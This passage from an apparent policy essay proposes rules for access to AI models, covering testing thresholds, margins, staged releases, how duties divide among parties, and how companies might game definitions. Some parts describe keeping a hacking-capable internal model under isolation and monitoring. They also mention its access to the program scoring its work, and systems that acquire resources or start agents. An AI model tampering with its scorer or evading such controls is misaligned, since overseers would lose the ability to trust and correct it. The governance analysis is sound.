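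*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) proposes that each duty should fall on whoever controls the relevant decision. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, compares AI with cars. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a drunk customer who then hurts someone. By the same principle, the medicines firm would be responsible for whether its assistant can only answer questions or can also change a prescription.

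The principle works least well when the last person to control a downloaded model wants to cause harm. Buytaert, who strongly supports open weights, would let a government block a release in that situation, but only with clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or comparably serious harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger.

### An illustrative rule

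The rule below combines parts of these designs. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

1. A developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before using or releasing it, if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations or the model was distilled from one that did.
2. It runs the tests with the deepest access it plans to give anyone.
3. The conditions of access depend on who receives it.
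4. The developer offers access it can withdraw before access it can't.
5. Each duty falls on whoever is able to carry it out.

Training compute is used only to decide which models need testing. Distilled models are included, following Hacker and Holweg's suggestion to presume that a student model has its teacher's capabilities unless there is evidence against it. The developer of a small distilled model could start with a cheap screening test and would need to do more testing only if the results were worrying.

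For models that need the full tests, testers with a set budget try to get dangerous help through each planned form of access $a$, then measure the result as a score $s(a)$. The developer may offer that access if

$$s(a)+m(a)<50$$

where $m(a)$ is a safety margin for methods that people haven't invented yet. Williams and colleagues call such margins "buffers". They cite a study of techniques for improving models after training, most of which raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A download needs a larger margin than a hosted service, because the developer can't tighten its safeguards later.

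Suppose a leading model gets these results:

| Access tested | Score | Margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with hosted safeguards | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning, with checks on the data and the tuned model | 38 | 5 | 43 |
| Fine-tuning without those checks | 47 | 5 | 52 |
| Download | 48 | 15 | 63 |

The company could offer chat and checked fine-tuning. The download scored below 50 in the test itself but fails because of the margin.

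A rule could give the public chat and an ordinary API. Customers who wanted fine-tuning would have to prove their identity and explain what they planned to build. Researchers could study activations on the company's machines, with limits on what they could take away, and evaluators would also get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) suggests comparing what experts and beginners can get out of the same model, which would help testers choose a realistic budget for each group.

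In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with a version with 124 million parameters and ending with the full version, with 1.5 billion. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed starting with a research paper, then offering an API, and publishing the weights once people understood the model's safety better.

Under the illustrative rule, a developer that wanted to publish the weights of a tested model would host it for six months first. Independent testers could fine-tune it throughout, since ordinary use might not reveal a danger. The developer would then repeat the tests with the latest methods. If the total for a download was still above 50, a regulator would apply Buytaert's two conditions and decide by a fixed deadline whether to block the release.

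The table divides the remaining duties.

| Party | What it controls | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training, testing and release | Test the model and tell customers how fine-tuning affects its safeguards |
| Host | Accounts and hosted fine-tuning | Vet customers, check tuned models and withdraw dangerous ones |
| Download site | Files and the information shown with them | Verify where a model came from and that nobody has tampered with the file |
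| Downstream developer | Its changes, and the tools its product can use | Compare the model before and after, and register if it knowingly removes safeguards |
| User | Its own requests | Answer for deliberate misuse |

One company may have several of these roles. Google is both the original developer and host of Gemini, but only the host when it serves DeepSeek's models. It couldn't reasonably be held responsible for DeepSeek's training data, though it could refuse to serve a suspicious customer.

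### Three invented models

**A small open-weight model.** A university group trains a model with 4 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens to recognise crop diseases, and wants farmers to download it. The training took about $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly 200 times less than the amount that requires testing, and the group didn't use a stronger model as a teacher, so it can publish the weights straight away. The requirements would be the same if the group hosted the model instead, because the model has no dangerous capability that a host would need to restrict access to. If a start-up later adapts it to give advice on pesticides, ordinary product law applies.

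**A leading model with hosted fine-tuning.** A company has trained the model whose test results appear above. The medicines firm can fine-tune it after an identity check, and the host tests the tuned version on subjects unrelated to medicine before the firm uses it. If the company then wants to publish the weights as well, it must first host the model for six months, test it again and probably persuade a regulator, even though the model has not changed. In this case, the requirements depend mostly on the level of access.

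**A leading model used only internally.** Another company has built a model that is far better at hacking than any on sale, and runs 10,000 copies of it as agents for its own research. Staff use a version without refusals, which scores 80. The limit of 50 applies only to access for outsiders, because otherwise nobody could study such a model. When a model used internally scores above 50, the company must instead use isolated test environments, keep monitors switched on, report serious incidents promptly, and give outside evaluators access.

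The company can't avoid these duties by promising never to sell the model. The model's own access to things such as the internet, passwords and the program that scores its work matters more in this case. The upper levels of Toh and Jain's scale of autonomy cover systems that act for long periods with delegated authority, and systems that can acquire resources or start further agents. Either would put a system in or near their top tier, even if its other test results were modest.

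The next table shows what the rule would require if each developer changed its plans.

| Model | Internal use | Hosted fine-tuning | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop model | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Leading model scoring 48 without safeguards | Basic security and regular retesting | Vetted customers and checks on tuned models | Six months of hosting, then probably a regulator's decision |
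| Hacking model scoring 80 without safeguards | Isolation, monitoring, incident reports and evaluators | Only if safeguards bring the total below 50 | The same process, with a refusal likely |

### Cost to small developers

Testing is expensive, and Williams and colleagues warn that regulation tends to burden start-ups most. There may also be too few experts. If thousands of firms had to write detailed safety arguments, many would probably write poor ones, and regulators wouldn't have time to read them properly.

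Hacker and Holweg would let small firms use templates and a simpler risk check, while leaving them as liable for harm as anyone else. This is reasonable for the medicines firm but not for every small firm, because a two-person company can remove the refusals from a strong model as easily as a large one can. Eligibility for the simpler requirements should depend on the original model and how the firm changed it, as well as on the number of employees.

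Williams and colleagues suggest a better way to save money. Firms that remove a model's safeguards could be exempt from testing it if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without them. Suppose the developer's test costs $2 million and 5,000 firms build on the model. If each firm spent $20,000 on its own tests, together they would spend $100 million, mostly repeating one another's work. The exemption should lapse if a firm makes the model much more capable, since the original test wouldn't cover that.

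### Gaming the definitions

Companies will look for ways around any definition. Under Hacker and Holweg's reading of the EU's AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider. The firm could avoid this by giving the model a name other than its own, such as "UnicornGPT". Williams and colleagues describe a more serious workaround, in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do. They suggest holding whoever has economic control responsible.

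The illustrative rule would need to define access by what people can do with it. If a customer can keep and run a model without the host, or can rebuild it from the data the host sends, that counts as a download, whatever the contract calls it. Kembery and Reed also warn that people may learn about one part of a model through access to another. They want exact definitions of terms such as "research organisation", because otherwise a company could describe almost any favoured customer as one.

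A deliberately weak test may be the hardest trick to detect. A developer that wants a score of 45 can use less computing power or assign inexperienced staff to the attack. The regulator should therefore have independent evaluators repeat some tests without telling the developer in advance which ones.

### Releases from other countries

Kembery and colleagues point out that a bad decision about access in one place creates risks everywhere. Companies also disagree about what is dangerous. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which warned in 2025 that its hosted Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. That measure doesn't show how well a model can help with weapons, and nobody had applied a common test of that to both models.

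A national rule can't solve this problem. If an equally dangerous foreign model is already available, a domestic ban fails Buytaert's second condition, and the regulator should normally allow the release. Today that would probably mean allowing a model whose only danger was its hacking ability, if that was at about the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model that gave a novice much better help with a biological weapon than any model already available for download would be a stronger candidate for a ban.

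The regulator would also need a fixed date for the comparison, so that a series of small steps at home and abroad couldn't add up to a dangerous release. Testing would still be useful where a ban was pointless, because governments and companies could use the results to prepare their defences. Shared tests might also make an international agreement easier, because countries could at least compare scores.

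### Entrenching large companies

Buytaert worries that rules only the largest AI companies can satisfy would protect them from competition without making anyone safer. The crop model shows how a rule can leave small developers alone, but it doesn't help a mid-sized company that wants to publish a model close to the leading ones. Hosting the model for six months is expensive for such a company, and by the end the model may be out of date. A public testing centre could reduce the cost, and the regulator could shorten the wait for a model that added little to what people could already download. The remaining disadvantage seems worth accepting for a model that might help cause a catastrophe, but not for one whose worst likely use is writing spam.

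The rule could also favour large companies by encouraging hosts to stop offering fine-tuning, since that is the easiest way to avoid the duties attached to it. Williams and colleagues fear that original developers might forbid all modifications, which would prevent useful work along with misuse. The company could still fine-tune the model for its own products, but its customers could no longer do so to compete with those products.

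### When a rule should require access

The case for compulsory access is strongest for evaluators. If a developer's duties depend on test results, someone else has to be able to check them, and the internal hacking model has no customers who might notice a problem. Toh and Jain would require structured access for auditors in both of their upper tiers. The EU can already demand very deep access, but only in connection with an investigation or unanswered questions about compliance. The illustrative rule would make such access routine for any model that scored above 50 without safeguards. The regulator would choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all covered companies, so that evaluators wouldn't need to please the company they were testing.

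Researchers have a weaker claim to access. Kembery and colleagues argue that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones aren't, this is a valuable time for safety research, and overly strict limits could waste it. But every project uses chips and staff time, and some proposals will be bad. Rules could require a company to publish its criteria, answer applications within a set time and explain refusals, without requiring it to accept everyone.

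Customers who lose access to fine-tuning need a different kind of help. Kembery and colleagues want governments to consider how to help people whose access is withdrawn, and Kembery and Reed want companies to plan how to reduce the burden on them. Forcing OpenAI to sell fine-tuning indefinitely would go too far, because the company would have to keep old models running despite their known flaws, and other companies might decide never to offer a service they couldn't later close.

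A minimum notice period would be easier to justify. The medicines firm has to check that a replacement model doesn't give doses either, and rare errors take a lot of testing to rule out. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a dose, the firm needs about 30,000 test answers without a single failure:

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 30{,}000$$

If a customer finds a failure, it has to change its product and start again. A rule could require hosts to give six months' notice before replacing a model, keep the old and new models available side by side during that time, and let customers export their training data, graders and test results. The host could still switch a model off at once if it discovered a serious danger.

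Letting customers take the adapter with them wouldn't help them much, because it doesn't work without the original weights. A company that retires a model could publish those weights if the model passed the test for allowing downloads. The law shouldn't normally force the company to do so, since the weights may reveal methods it still uses. But the law could require the company to consider publishing them and to give customers a reason if it refused.
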